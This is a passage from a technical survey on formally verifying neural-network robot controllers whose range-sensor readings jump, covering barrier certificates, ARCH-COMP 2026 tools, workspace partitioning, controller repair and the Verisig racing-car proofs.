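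A command can also jump where the distance measurement has only a kink. In another of Cortés's examples, a robot in a square room always moves directly away from the nearest wall. On a diagonal, where two walls are equally near, the distance to the nearest wall is continuous but the robot's direction changes by 90 degrees. The Filippov solution follows the diagonal to the centre of the room at about 0.7 times the robot's normal speed.

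In an impact, the velocity itself changes instantly. Verifiers usually describe impacts and switching with a hybrid automaton, in which a surface called a guard marks the states where the mode changes. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026), the competition's report on linear systems, describes a spacecraft whose controller changes mode when it comes within 100 metres of its target. In the report's gearbox benchmark, the reachable set can meet several guards at once, much as a box of robot positions can lie across several jump lines. A brake benchmark switches 1,001 times, but at set times, which is easier because all states switch together.

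A guard takes effect whenever the system reaches it, but a jump in the sensor readings matters only when the controller takes a scan. The robot can cross a jump line between scans without affecting its command. The verifier therefore has to handle sensor jumps only once per control period, but it must check for contact throughout the period.

### Safety certificates

Some methods look for a barrier certificate instead of computing the reachable set step by step. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is at most zero on the starting set, is positive on the unsafe set, and never goes from zero or less to a positive value in one step. If such a function exists, no run can reach an unsafe state. Tools usually search among continuous functions such as polynomials or neural networks, but a discontinuous loop can be safe without having a continuous certificate.

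Suppose the robot on the line p1 = 1 has a second ray that points north and reads 10 − p2. When the eastward reading is long, a new controller uses the northward reading to halve the robot's distance above height 6. When the eastward reading is short, it moves the robot down by 1 metre. Heights below 5.5 are unsafe. A robot that starts at 6.05 moves to 6.025, then 6.0125, and so on. It never reaches 6, so it stays safe. B must be at most zero at all these heights and, if it is continuous, also at their limit, 6. But a robot at exactly 6 has a short reading and moves to 5, which is unsafe, so B would have to become positive in one step. No continuous certificate therefore exists, but a discontinuous one does, with B = −1 above 6 and up to 6.05, and B = 1 everywhere else.

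This robot is safe only on paper, since the smallest persistent downward error would eventually put it at 6 or below. In discrete time, a continuous certificate can be missing only when safety is as fragile as this. Suppose the system stays safe even when errors of up to some size μ shift the starting state and every later state. Let V be the set of all states it can reach with such errors. From any state in V, the exact next state lies at least μ inside V, because every error smaller than μ must also lead to a state in V. The function

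B(x) = μ/2 − (distance from x to the nearest state outside V)

is continuous and meets all the conditions, however many jumps the loop has. *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (2017) proves a related result for differential equations: if a system is robustly safe, it has a barrier certificate. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (2015) connects robustness to smooth Lyapunov functions, which prove stability instead of safety. It notes that some discontinuous controllers lack robustness and that a sampled implementation can avoid the problem.

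A certificate can be hard to find or check even when we know it exists. To check B on a box of states, a tool has to bound B at the next state, which depends on the sensor reading. If the box spans a jump, the bound has to account for the same 6-metre gap as before.

Continuous certificates can be insufficient for other reasons too. *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) gives a safe system that has no continuous certificate if the certificate must depend only on the state and never increase along a run. The paper solves this by letting the certificate depend on time as well. In *Necessary and Sufficient Lyapunov-Like Conditions for Reach-Avoid Verification*, Xue (2026) studies whether some sequence of commands can bring a system to a target while keeping it safe. For continuous dynamics, Xue proves that such commands exist exactly when there is a certificate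 from a class that permits certain jumps, but obtains a continuous certificate only under an extra condition on how the commands spread the next states. Neither theorem applies directly to a loop with a fixed controller and a sensor whose readings jump, because the loop's next state is not a continuous function of its current state.

*Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes, 2024) uses a continuous-time condition based on Filippov solutions. In the simplest case, no Filippov velocity near the boundary of the safe set may reduce the safety margin faster than an allowed rate, which falls to zero at the boundary. The first hovering controller meets this condition for the band from 5.9 to 6.1, because the robot moves down near the top and up near the bottom. The jump at 6 is in the middle of the band, where the condition does not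 apply. But if the controller took a scan only every 0.2 seconds, a robot at height 6 would move to 6.2 and leave the band. A continuous-time certificate therefore does not cover a sampled controller without an additional argument.

A jump on the boundary of the safe set is harder to handle. Alyaseen and colleagues show that a controller is generally unsafe if it enforces only the safety constraint that is active at the current state. With discontinuous dynamics, the constraints and velocities just across a dividing surface also matter.

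### Networks that give a ray little weight

A scan has many rays, and any one of them may have little effect on the network's output. If the steering command changes by 0.1 degrees per metre of one reading, a 6-metre jump changes it by only 0.6 degrees. The hull of the readings then adds little to the reachable set, and the verifier may be able to prove safety without treating the jump separately.

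Whether this happens depends on an input's weight multiplied by the width of its interval. Li and colleagues use this product to choose which input to split. For a ray with a weight of 0.05 and an interval 6.2 metres wide, the product is 0.31, which is more than the 0.2 for a ray with a weight of 1 and an interval 0.2 metres wide.

Several rays can also jump at the same corner. About 15 rays can have jump lines that cross a 20-centimetre region 3 metres from the corner. If each of those 15 readings can change the steering by 0.6 degrees in the same direction, together they can change it by 9 degrees, more than half the racing car's maximum steering angle to either side.

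How much one ray affects the network's output depends on the other readings, so a ray that hardly matters in an open room may matter a great deal beside an obstacle. If a 6-metre change in one ray's reading has no effect on the output, that ray does not help the robot avoid the obstacle, and the robot's safety must depend on other rays.

Training can reduce a network's sensitivity. The competition's navigation benchmark includes one controller trained in the standard way and one trained on whole sets of inputs to make it more robust. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. Both controllers receive the robot's state directly, so these times don't show how well such training would work on a scan with jumps.

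### The tools and benchmarks of ARCH-COMP 2026

Four tools competed in the neural network controller category of the 2026 competition. Some of them use zonotopes, which are convex sets made by adding line segments to a centre point. Polynomial zonotopes replace the segments with polynomial terms, so they can be curved and non-convex.

| Tool | How it represents sets |
|---|---|
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes |
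| CROWN-Reach | Taylor models for the motion, linear bounds for the network |
| immrax | intervals and polytopes (convex sets with flat sides), with linear bounds for the network |
| JuliaReach | Taylor models for the motion, zonotopes for the network |

Each of these sets is a single connected piece, so none of them can represent the readings from 2.8 to 3 and from 8.8 to 9 metres without including some of the readings in between. A tool can store the two ranges as separate sets, but then it has to handle two cases. Hybrid zonotopes can represent sets with several separate pieces, but the descriptions of the four tools don't mention them.

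The categories without neural networks mostly use similar representations. The report on nonlinear systems, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026), also describes KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for symbolic reasoning about systems with discrete jumps, and PRoTECT, which searches for polynomial barrier certificates and accepts only polynomial dynamics. In one of the report's benchmarks, a car follows a planned path using a state measured with error, but the error in each position coordinate is at most 0.002 and the measurement has no jumps.

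None of the 12 neural network benchmarks has a range sensor or a reading that jumps. In the navigation task, the robot must avoid an obstacle, but the network receives the robot's position, heading and speed. The cruise-control network receives a distance, but this is the difference between the positions of two cars in the same lane, and no other object can come between them. The benchmark networks have at most 12 inputs, compared with the 21 or 41 rays in the racing-car proofs.

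The benchmark most similar to a sensor whose readings jump is VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. A network scores nine possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the best score. The advisory therefore changes abruptly where two advisories tie for the best score. CORA and JuliaReach had no built-in support for this benchmark, partly because it uses several networks, so their developers wrote special algorithms for it. CROWN-Reach bounded the scores at each step and checked that only one advisory was possible for the entire set of states. This check cannot succeed if states in the set lead to different advisories, but the starting altitudes span only 4 feet, which makes it easier for all the states to lead to the same one.

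## Dividing the workspace so that every reading has a simple formula

Between jumps, a range reading is a simple function of the robot's position. If a verifier first divides the workspace along the positions where readings jump, each ray has one continuous formula within each piece, and no bound has to cover a jump. Sun and colleagues divide the whole workspace this way in advance, then build a finite model of the robot from the pieces and search it for safe starting positions.

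### Drawing the cells

The method draws a segment from every corner of the room and the obstacles in the direction opposite to each ray, stopping at the first wall or obstacle. In the example of the 10-metre room with the square obstacle, four rays point north, east, south and west. The obstacle's south-west corner, at (4, 4), gets one segment running west to (0, 4) and another running south to (4, 0). The other two directions run along the obstacle's faces and add nothing. The four obstacle corners give eight segments, and the room's corners give none.

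Next, the program finds where the segments cross. It uses a plane sweep, a standard algorithm that moves an imaginary horizontal line down the floor plan and lists the segments the line currently cuts, from left to right. Two segments must be neighbours in this list just before they cross, so the program tests only neighbours. The list changes only where a segment starts, ends or crosses another, so the program skips from one such point to the next. For M segments with I crossings, the running time is at most proportional to (M + I) log M.

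Finally, the program walks along the segments and walls, always taking the rightmost turn, until it returns to its starting point. Each closed walk encloses one cell.

### Why the scan is affine in each cell

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, such as 10 − p1. To show that the scan is affine in a cell, we first need to know that each ray hits the same wall from every point in the cell.

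Each of the robot's rays keeps hitting the same wall while the robot moves around inside a cell. To switch walls, a ray would have to pass through a corner with nothing between the robot and that corner. The robot would then be on the segment that the method drew backwards from the corner, but these segments only form the edges of cells.

The wall lies on a straight line, which we can write as n · z = c, where n is a fixed vector, c is a fixed number and z is any point on the line. If the robot is at p and the ray has direction e, the ray hits the wall at p + r e, where r is the reading. Putting this point into the equation of the line gives

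r = (c − n · p) / (n · e)

With a fixed heading, e never changes, so the denominator is constant. It is also nonzero, because a ray that hits a wall can't be parallel to it. The reading is therefore affine in p.

Sun and colleagues give the network a processed scan, which replaces each reading r with the pair (r cos θ, r sin θ). These two numbers are how far east and north of the robot the ray lands. Since θ is fixed, they are also affine in p. For a north-east ray that hits the obstacle's west face, the reading is √2 (4 − p1) and the processed pair is (4 − p1, 4 − p1).

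The paper's own proof that each ray keeps to one wall relies on the claim that a polygon has at most two parallel edges, which is true only of convex polygons. When the only ray points east, the room has a C-shaped cell with four east–west edges. The argument above does not depend on convexity, so one formula still holds throughout that cell.

### The convex-hull step

The algorithm stores each cell as the convex hull of its corners, because the solver it later uses handles only convex sets. This is wrong for the C-shaped cell, whose hull is the whole room. The algorithm would apply the formula 10 − p1 even in the strip west of the obstacle, and the safety search would mark the entire C as unsafe from the start, because the hull contains the obstacle.

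The paper assumes a convex room, convex obstacles and rays spaced evenly around the full circle, which nearly rules this case out. With two or more rays, neighbouring directions are at most 180 degrees apart. The free space around an obstacle corner spans more than 180 degrees, but the segments from that corner cut it into angles of 180 degrees or less. Every cell is therefore already convex, like the eight rectangles in the four-ray room, and taking its convex hull changes nothing. A C-shaped cell can still occur under these assumptions, but only when the sensor has a single ray.

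Dividing the workspace takes more care when the sensor's rays point mostly forward. If one ray points north and one points east, no segment starts at the obstacle's north-east corner, and an L-shaped cell remains along the north and east walls. The racing car of Ivanov and colleagues has a 90-degree gap behind it, which is narrow enough to avoid this problem, although the car's heading is not fixed.

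Neighbouring cells share their edges, and on a jump line their formulas give different readings. Under the paper's definitions, a position on such a line belongs to both cells and counts as safe if either cell is safe. An implementation should instead assign the line only to the cell whose formula gives the shorter reading, because that reading is the true one there.

### Testing whether a move is possible

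Each region of the finite model combines a cell with an interval for every other variable, such as speed. To decide whether it can remove a move from one region to another, the method tests whether any state in the first region leads to a state in the second in one step.

The unknowns are the current state, the scan, the input and output of every neuron, the command and the next state. The dynamics and the sensor formulas relate them linearly. Only the ReLUs are nonlinear, and each one either passes its input through (on) or outputs zero (off). Once we fix which ReLUs are on, the whole problem is linear, and a convex-programming solver can decide whether it has a solution.

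A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ on/off patterns, too many to try one at a time. Sun and colleagues use satisfiability modulo convex programming (SMC), in which a Boolean solver chooses a pattern using only the logical constraints and a convex solver checks it against the numerical ones. If the pattern is impossible, the convex solver finds a small group of constraints that contradict each other, and the Boolean solver discards every pattern that contains the same contradiction. The method keeps the move if the solvers find a solution and removes it if they run out of patterns.

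Suppose the robot in the example room moves only east and west, and its network uses only the eastward reading r. The network has two ReLUs:

A = max(0, r − 1) and B = max(0, 0.5 − r)

In each step the robot moves A/2 metres east and B metres west. It therefore approaches whatever is ahead until it is about 1 metre away, and backs off if it is closer than half a metre. In the rectangle west of the obstacle, r = 4 − p1, and the four patterns give:

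| Pattern | Where it occurs | Next value of p1 |
|---|---|---|
| A on, B off | p1 below 3 | (3 + p1)/2, which is below 3 |
| both off | p1 from 3 to 3.5 | unchanged |
| A off, B on | p1 above 3.5 | 3.5 |
| both on | nowhere, since r cannot be above 1 and below 0.5 | – |

No pattern takes the robot to the rectangle east of the obstacle, where p1 is at least 6, so the method removes that move.

The contradiction in the last row does not depend on the target region, so the method searches for such contradictions once for each source region, without the dynamics or the target, and reuses them in every test that starts there. In the south-west corner cell, where r is at least 6, this search leaves only the pattern with A on and B off.

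The method also reduces the number of tests by using a few of the rays to divide the floor into coarser cells. If a test shows that the robot cannot move from a source region to a coarse cell, it rules out moves to all the smaller cells inside that cell. The test can safely replace a coarse cell with its hull, even if the cell is C-shaped, because it uses only the source's sensor formula. Enlarging the target this way may leave impossible moves in the model, but it cannot remove a possible one.

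### From moves to safe starting positions

The backward search starts by marking every region that contains a point of an obstacle or an outer wall. In the four-ray room, this rule marks all eight rectangles and leaves no safe positions. Doubling the rays to eight, 45 degrees apart, doesn't help, because each of the resulting 32 regions touches a wall or the obstacle, some only at a corner.

To get a useful result, we therefore need extra cuts that separate a border along the walls from the rest of the workspace. If we cut the western rectangle at p1 = 0.5 and p1 = 3.75, the example robot moves from any position in the middle piece to one with p1 between 1.75 and 3.5, which is still in the middle piece. The search never marks this piece, so a robot that starts there is safe for all time.

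The two border pieces stay marked although the robot is safe there. From p1 = 0.2 it moves to 1.6, and from 3.9 it backs off to 3.5. The method is sound, but the safe set it finds can be smaller than the true one, and Sun and colleagues say they do not guarantee finding the largest. The method treats a whole region as unsafe if any position in it is dangerous. The model can also join moves that no single run makes in sequence. This happens when the robot enters a region in one part but can reach danger only from another part. Smaller regions reduce both effects but increase the number of tests.

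The method is sound only under certain conditions. The paper defines a safe run as one that is outside every obstacle at each sampling instant, so a robot that clips a corner between two instants still counts as safe. A next state that is beyond a wall or above the modelled range of speeds belongs to no region, so the model needs an additional unsafe state to represent it. In the published version, Sun and colleagues add that rounding errors in the solver could matter and that they did not analyse them. The solver removes a move when it finds no solution, so a rounding error could make it remove a move the real robot can make.

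### What the experiments measured

Dividing the floor is fast. With 8 corners and 8 rays, the program found 111 regions in about 0.015 seconds. With 12 corners, the results were:

| Rays | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 137 | 0.03 s |
| 38 | 2,418 | 0.54 s |
| 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 s |
| 218 | 76,337 | 37.1 s |
| 298 | 142,487 | 86.6 s |

The number of regions grows roughly as the square of the number of rays, not exponentially as the paper says. The exponent is 1.84 between 8 and 38 rays and 2.00 between 218 and 298. The number of corners has a weaker effect. With 38 rays, going from 8 corners to 12 multiplies the number of regions by only 1.3.

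The algorithm tests pairs of regions, so the number of times it must analyse the network grows only with the square of the number of regions, not exponentially as the paper states.

In the preparation step, Sun and colleagues found that only 11 ReLU patterns could occur in one region for a network with 32 neurons, out of 2³², or 4.3 billion, combinations. (Their neuron counts seem to include two outputs that have no ReLU, so 2³⁰, about 1.1 billion, is probably the right comparison.) The number is small largely because the whole scan depends on just two position coordinates inside a cell, so each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches along a straight line across the cell. Thirty lines cut a cell into at most 466 pieces, by the same formula that limits the number of cells, and each piece has one pattern. This limit does not depend on the number of rays.

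Finding the patterns took 2.8 seconds for that network and almost two and a half hours for one with 702 neurons. Depth affected the time more than size did. Networks with 102 neurons took 43 seconds with one hidden layer and 293 seconds with two, although the number of possible patterns was similar, at 68 and 58. With three hidden layers, a network of only 62 neurons took three and a half hours. Sun and colleagues suggest that a contradiction among early neurons rules out more patterns than one among later neurons.

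The preparation made the transition tests far faster:

| Neurons | Hidden layers | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82 | 1 | 50.1 s | 0.51 s |
| 22 | 2 | 15.9 s | 0.11 s |
| 32 | 3 | 388.5 s | 0.39 s |
| 82 | 2 | over 1 hour | 2.6 s |
| 182 | 2 | over 1 hour | 193.7 s |

Without preparation, 14 of the 17 networks tested exceeded the one-hour limit. The last column excludes preparation time. Judging by networks of similar size, preparation probably took about 15 seconds for the 82-neuron network with one hidden layer, so a single test would be only about three times faster once that time is included. The larger saving comes from reusing the contradictions for every target.

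Manganaris and colleagues describe the work as a method for verifying a simulated quadrotor, but neither version of the paper reports a complete safe set for any robot. The experiments cover the division of the floor, the preparation and the transition tests, but not the backward search.

The reported times suggest why. For an 82-neuron network with two hidden layers, preparation took an average of 124 seconds per region over eight regions. At that rate, preparing the 2,418 regions of the 38-ray workspace would take about three and a half days. If 2.6 seconds is the time to test one ordered pair of regions, testing all 5.8 million pairs would take about six months on one processor, even before the speeds are divided into intervals. The coarse cells would remove many of these tests, and the work is easy to run in parallel, but the paper does not report how much time either would save.

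### Where the method applies

The fixed heading is the most restrictive assumption, since it excludes any vehicle that steers by turning. The dynamics must be linear, although the paper notes that some nonlinear robots qualify after a change of variables makes their equations linear. The obstacles must be convex polygons at known positions. The published version also assumes a noiseless scanner, but says the method could be extended to bounded noise.

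The sensor model has no range limit, but one would be easy to add. With a fixed heading, the positions where a ray reads exactly the maximum range lie on a line parallel to the wall it hits. The algorithm would need one more cut along each such line, for example at p1 = 5 for an eastward ray with a 5-metre limit.

Manganaris and colleagues rank finite models as the most formal and least scalable of the verification methods they survey. They object that such models grow too fast and are unfaithful to the environment. The second objection is weaker here because the regions of Sun and colleagues cover every position on the floor, so making the model finite adds behaviours but loses none. An error in the map or the sensor formula can still make the model unfaithful, but it would also affect a method that steps sets forward through the same map.

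A finite model takes more work, but it can be used to answer a wider range of questions. Manganaris and colleagues point out that it supports complex requirements over time, such as repeatedly visiting two offices while staying out of an occupied conference room. The methods they group under reachability are mostly used to prove that a robot reaches one region and avoids another.

### Controllers designed around cells

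Much of the computation goes into analysing a network trained without regard to the cells. Some later work avoids this by fixing the cells before training. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (2021) builds a finite model that covers every continuous piecewise-affine controller, including all ReLU networks. It divides these controllers into groups and determines which groups are safe in each region by computing where each group could take the robot from there. During training, a projection step adjusts the weights so that the network uses only safe pieces in every region. The robot's dynamics may be nonlinear.

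Another option is to repair a network after it fails. *Safe-by-Repair* (2021) starts with one state where a ReLU controller is known to behave unsafely and a separate set of states where it has been verified as safe. The controller must have a two-level lattice architecture, in which the output is a maximum of minimums of affine functions. The method solves one convex problem to correct the command at the unsafe state and a second to ensure that the network outputs the correction, while keeping the verified states safe. Its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so it can fail even when a repair exists.

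Correcting a single state may be too late, however, because a car approaching an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) looks for the earlier step at which a different action would have helped. Its controllers divide the state space into boxes and apply one constant action in each. The action jumps at the edges of the boxes, but the verifier splits its sets along those edges, so every set has one exact action and the verifier doesn't have to bound a network's output.

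ReachECO steps boxes of states forward until one of them could become unsafe. It then searches for a different action to take in that box. If none works, it goes back one step and searches for an action that allows two safe steps, and so on. Different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for one action per cell that resolves all the failures, giving priority to actions close to the original ones. The resulting patch leaves the controller unchanged in every other cell.

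Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the tool certifies is safe in the model and that the procedure always ends. If it searches all available actions, it also finds a repair whenever one exists that its own bounds can verify. They tested it on three tasks:

- In adaptive cruise control, it repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for unlimited time. For starting distances up to 30 metres, this took 163 seconds on average if the tool did not record the states from which a collision is unavoidable, 29 seconds if it learned them along the way, and 3 seconds if it knew them in advance. Retraining with knowledge of only the collision states produced no controller that was completely safe even in simulation. Retraining that could use the full set of states from which a collision is unavoidable did produce certified controllers, but it took longer than ReachECO and changed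 their behaviour more.
- In a spacecraft docking task, it certified all three controllers. For the one with the most unsafe behaviour, it changed 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.
- In a car navigation task, 1,000 simulated runs of the controller had shown no unsafe behaviour, but verification failed after three steps. Changing 39 cells in 42 seconds was enough to certify it.

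The simulated runs almost never visited some of the 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues say the tool may have removed rare dangers there, or it may have changed harmless actions because its bounds were too loose to show that they were harmless. They name the restriction to low-dimensional systems and the coarse bounds as the main limits of the work.

All three controllers receive the state directly. A controller with a range sensor could instead choose its action from rounded readings. If the heading is fixed, each reading is affine in position within a cell of the floor, so the positions where it crosses a rounding threshold lie on a straight line. The regions where the action is constant would then be polygons, which a verifier could compute exactly.

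A repair would still face an obstacle that does not arise when the controller knows its state, because different positions can produce the same scan. In the four-ray room, a robot at (2, 5) and a robot at (8, 5) both measure 2 metres to the east and west and 5 metres to the north and south. Every position in the western rectangle shares its scan with the position 6 metres east of it in the same way. If two such positions need different commands, no repair can provide them unless the controller also remembers earlier scans or has another sensor.

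## Following each surface a ray could hit as a separate case

Dividing the whole floor in advance works best when the robot keeps a fixed heading and its physics are simple. A verifier that steps sets of states forward can instead split its current set, and only when that set lies across a jump. At each scan, it checks which surfaces each ray could hit from the current set. If a ray could hit two, the verifier splits the set along the jump set and applies the formula that holds in each part. It then follows the parts as separate branches, and the robot is safe if every branch is safe.

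Following each surface separately solves the problem of the robot that hovers at the obstacle's edge, moving 10 centimetres down on a long reading and up on a short one. The verifier splits the starting interval of 5.95 to 6.05 metres at the edge, which is at a height of 6 metres. In the lower part the reading is exactly 3 metres, so the robot moves up to between 6.05 and 6.1. In the upper part it is exactly 9 metres, so the robot moves down to between 5.9 and 5.95. At the next scan neither part contains the edge, and each moves back to where it began. Including the motion between scans, the two branches stay between 5.9 and 6.1 forever. Without the split, the bound was 2.1 metres wide after one second.

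With the reversed controller, the branches move apart, and the verifier no longer has to include the heights between them, which the robot cannot reach.

### Writing the cases as a hybrid automaton

A hybrid automaton is a standard way to describe such cases. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a set of modes and continuous variables. Each mode has its own differential equations and an invariant, a condition that must hold while the system stays in that mode. A guard specifies when the system may switch to another mode, and a reset changes the variables at the switch.

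The hovering robot has two modes, Up and Down, and two variables, its height and a clock. The height rises by 1 metre per second in Up and falls by 1 metre per second in Down. In both modes, the invariant is that the clock is at most 0.1 seconds. When the clock reaches 0.1, the robot enters Down if its height is above 6 metres and Up otherwise, and a reset returns the clock to zero. If part of a reachable set satisfies one guard and part satisfies the other, the verifier follows both switches in separate branches.

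### The racing car and its four walls

The racing-car study, a 2019 preprint that appeared in final form in 2020, applies the same idea to a car that turns. Ivanov and colleagues describe the motion with four equations, which become the following once their measured constants are filled in:

dp1/dt = v cos θ

dp2/dt = v sin θ

dv/dt = 1.633 (2.4 − v)

dθ/dt = (v / 0.45) tan δ

The car has position (p1, p2), speed v and heading θ, and the network commands the steering angle δ. The speed approaches 2.4 metres per second, and the axles are 0.45 metres apart. At top speed and the full steering angle of 15 degrees, the heading changes by about 8 degrees between scans.

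The standard model also includes a slip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Most tools for hybrid systems cannot handle the arctangent in its formula, so Ivanov and colleagues set the slip angle to zero. Their formula gives a slip angle of 7.6 degrees at full steering, but they saw no significant difference in how well the model predicted the car's motion when they left it out.

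Inside a right turn, the rays can reach four walls: the left and right walls of the hallway the car is leaving, and the near and far walls of the one it is entering. The left and far walls meet at the outer corner, and the right and near walls meet at the inner corner. Let φ be the direction of a ray, measured from the direction of the first hallway and positive to the left. It is the sum of the car's heading and the ray's fixed angle on the car. With d for the perpendicular distance to the wall in question, the readings are:

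| Wall | Ray direction | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| left | left of the outer corner | d / cos(90° − φ) |
| far | from the outer corner to −90° | d / cos φ |
| near | from −90° to the inner corner | d / cos(180° + φ) |
| right | past the inner corner | d / cos(90° + φ) |

The readings are continuous at all three boundaries between these cases. The two corners cause only kinks, because rays from a car inside the turn can reach both of the walls that meet at each corner. At −90°, the ray points straight down the next hallway, parallel to the near and far walls. Both formulas grow without limit near this angle, but the model caps readings at 5 metres, so the reading is 5 metres on both sides of the boundary.

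Jumps occur only before the car draws level with the inner corner. If the corner is s metres ahead and the next hallway is w metres wide, the reading jumps from s/cos φ at the corner to (s + w)/cos φ just past it, a difference of w/cos φ. The jump is 1.9 metres in the earlier example of a 1.5-metre-wide hallway with the car 1 metre before the corner. In that hallway, the 5-metre cap makes the jump smaller when the corner is more than about 3.4 metres ahead or less than about 0.3 metres ahead.

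The automaton has one case per wall, so it splits a set at kinks as well as at jumps. Splitting at a kink still helps because the study's tool uses Taylor models, which are less accurate across a kink. The study's path counts don't distinguish between the two kinds of split.

### Turning the network into modes

Verisig, the tool in the study, makes the network part of the same automaton. It uses the fact that the slope of tanh is 1 − tanh². For a neuron whose weighted sum is z, Verisig introduces a variable g that starts at 0 and changes at the rate z(1 − g²) for one unit of artificial time. When that time is up, g equals tanh(z). If z can be anything between 0.5 and 1, the reachable set of g at that moment is the range of the neuron's output, 0.46 to 0.76.

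Each layer of the network becomes a mode in which all its neurons evolve together. When the artificial clock reaches 1, a reset computes the weighted sums for the next layer. The car's clock is paused during this time, so the network is treated as running instantly. One control period consists of the sensor's cases, then the network's layers, then a tenth of a second of driving. Flow*, a tool that bounds the behaviour of hybrid automata with Taylor models, computes the reachable sets for all three stages.

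Taylor models also capture how the readings depend on one another, since all 21 come from the same position and heading. Ivanov and colleagues say that giving each reading its own interval would vastly over-approximate the network's output.

Following every neuron through artificial time is slow. Their article therefore introduces a version of Verisig that replaces this step with a polynomial approximation of tanh and a proven bound on its error. Some slices of the racing car's starting range took more than a day with the original version and less than an hour with the new one.

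### What the racing-car study proved

Each proof covers seven seconds of driving, long enough for the car to make the turn and get about halfway down the next hallway. The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the first hallway and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls. Verisig was the only tool in which Ivanov and colleagues could encode the sensor model.

They trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons, using two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and its more stable successor, TD3. The training penalised large steering angles outside turns, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify. To verify each controller, they split the starting range into 5-millimetre slices, then tried 2 and finally 1 millimetre if verification failed. They gave up on a controller if verification with 1-millimetre slices had not finished after 10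 hours.

| Training | Neurons per layer | Rays | Controllers verified | Average paths per slice | Average hours per slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.3–2.0 | 1.1–1.6 |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.5–2.1 | 4.5–4.7 |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 2.2–2.8 | 1.3–2.4 |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.8–3.0 | 3.8–6.4 |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | all but 2 of 100 slices | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – |
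| TD3 | 64 and 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – | – |

Verisig verified ten of the twelve 21-ray controllers. The preprint had reported seven, with slightly different path counts. The proof for the smaller 41-ray network does not cover the full starting range because of the two unfinished slices. All these proofs apply only to the model, and some of the verified controllers still crashed in a real hallway.

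Ivanov and colleagues put the network's share of the verification time at roughly 10%, but it was 8–12% for the 21-ray networks with 64 neurons per layer and 17–20% for those with 128. For the 41-ray network it was only 5%, because the extra rays add much more work to the sensor model than to the network.

The 41-ray network averaged no more paths per slice than the 21-ray networks of the same size and training, but its slices were 2 millimetres wide instead of 5. Each path also took about 1.6 hours, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 hours for the 21-ray networks. The extra rays therefore made the proof take longer.

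The difficulty of verification varied with the training algorithm as well as the number of rays. Verisig could not verify two of the 21-ray controllers even with 1-millimetre slices, and both were trained with DDPG. Of the four DDPG controllers it did verify, three needed 2-millimetre slices, while 5 millimetres was enough for every 21-ray TD3 controller. In simulation, two of the DDPG controllers that needed the finer slices took very different paths from nearby starting positions. A network this sensitive turns a small set of positions into a wide range of commands, so the set of positions grows quickly.

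### Why branches multiply

A seven-second run includes about 70 scans. If every scan split every branch in two, the run would end with 2⁷⁰ branches, or about 10²¹. The averages of 1.3 to 3.0 show that most scans split nothing when the slices are narrow.

Sometimes, though, the same boundary splits a set repeatedly. This can happen even with the hovering robot if the verifier stores only closed intervals, which include their endpoints. It then has to store the upper part of the starting interval as 6 to 6.05, although the reading at exactly 6 is short. Two steps later both branches touch height 6 again, so each splits into an interval and a single point. All the resulting branches return to height 6 every second step, and the total doubles each time, reaching 32 after one second and about 34 billion after seven. The extra branches don't tighten the bound, which is still 5.9 to 6.1. Here the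 verifier could discard every new branch, because each new point lies inside an interval it is already following.

A car's branches are harder to discard. Once two branches receive different steering commands, they follow different paths and meet later boundaries at different places and times. Each branch also accumulates its own approximation error, which enlarges its set of possible states. A larger set is more likely to lie across a boundary at the next scan and split into more branches.

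Ivanov (2021) measured this branching on a 21-ray car that drives around several kinds of turn. With starting positions in squares of 5 by 5 millimetres, verification averaged about 7 to 8 branches for 90-degree turns and 12 to 15 for 120-degree turns, where more open space lets the rays reach different walls. Some squares produced more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours to verify. When the starting position was uncertain only across the hallway, the averages fell to between 2 and 3.5. The controller also uses networks to recognise which kind of turn the car is in, and their yes-or-no outputs create further branches.

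Anything else in the model that has two possible outcomes multiplies the cases in the same way. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Robey and colleagues, 2023) adds a learned model of missing returns to the 21-ray car. When that model could mark a ray as either missing or present, the verifier has to follow both possibilities. The verifier followed 6.9 branches on average, and the proof for a 20-centimetre starting range needed 8,236 slices, averaging about 0.02 millimetres wide. At three hours per slice, that is 2.8 years of processor time, although the slices can run in parallel.

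### The error from cutting along a slanted or curved boundary

The verifier can cut the hovering robot's interval exactly at 6. For the car, the boundary depends on heading as well as position, and the verifier usually cannot store the two parts of a set exactly. A Taylor model, for example, describes a set as the values of a polynomial over a box. The simplest way to cut the set is to shrink the box, but a smaller box cannot match a slanted boundary exactly. If the boundary runs from one corner of the box to the opposite one, neither part fits into a smaller box, so both of the verifier's branches still contain the whole original set.

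Suppose the car is again 1 metre before the inner corner, in the middle of the hallway, and its position is uncertain by 5 millimetres in the direction of travel. The ray direction at which the reading jumps differs by 0.14 degrees between the two ends of this set. If the verifier stores each part as a box, a branch can therefore include headings up to 0.14 degrees on the wrong side of the boundary.

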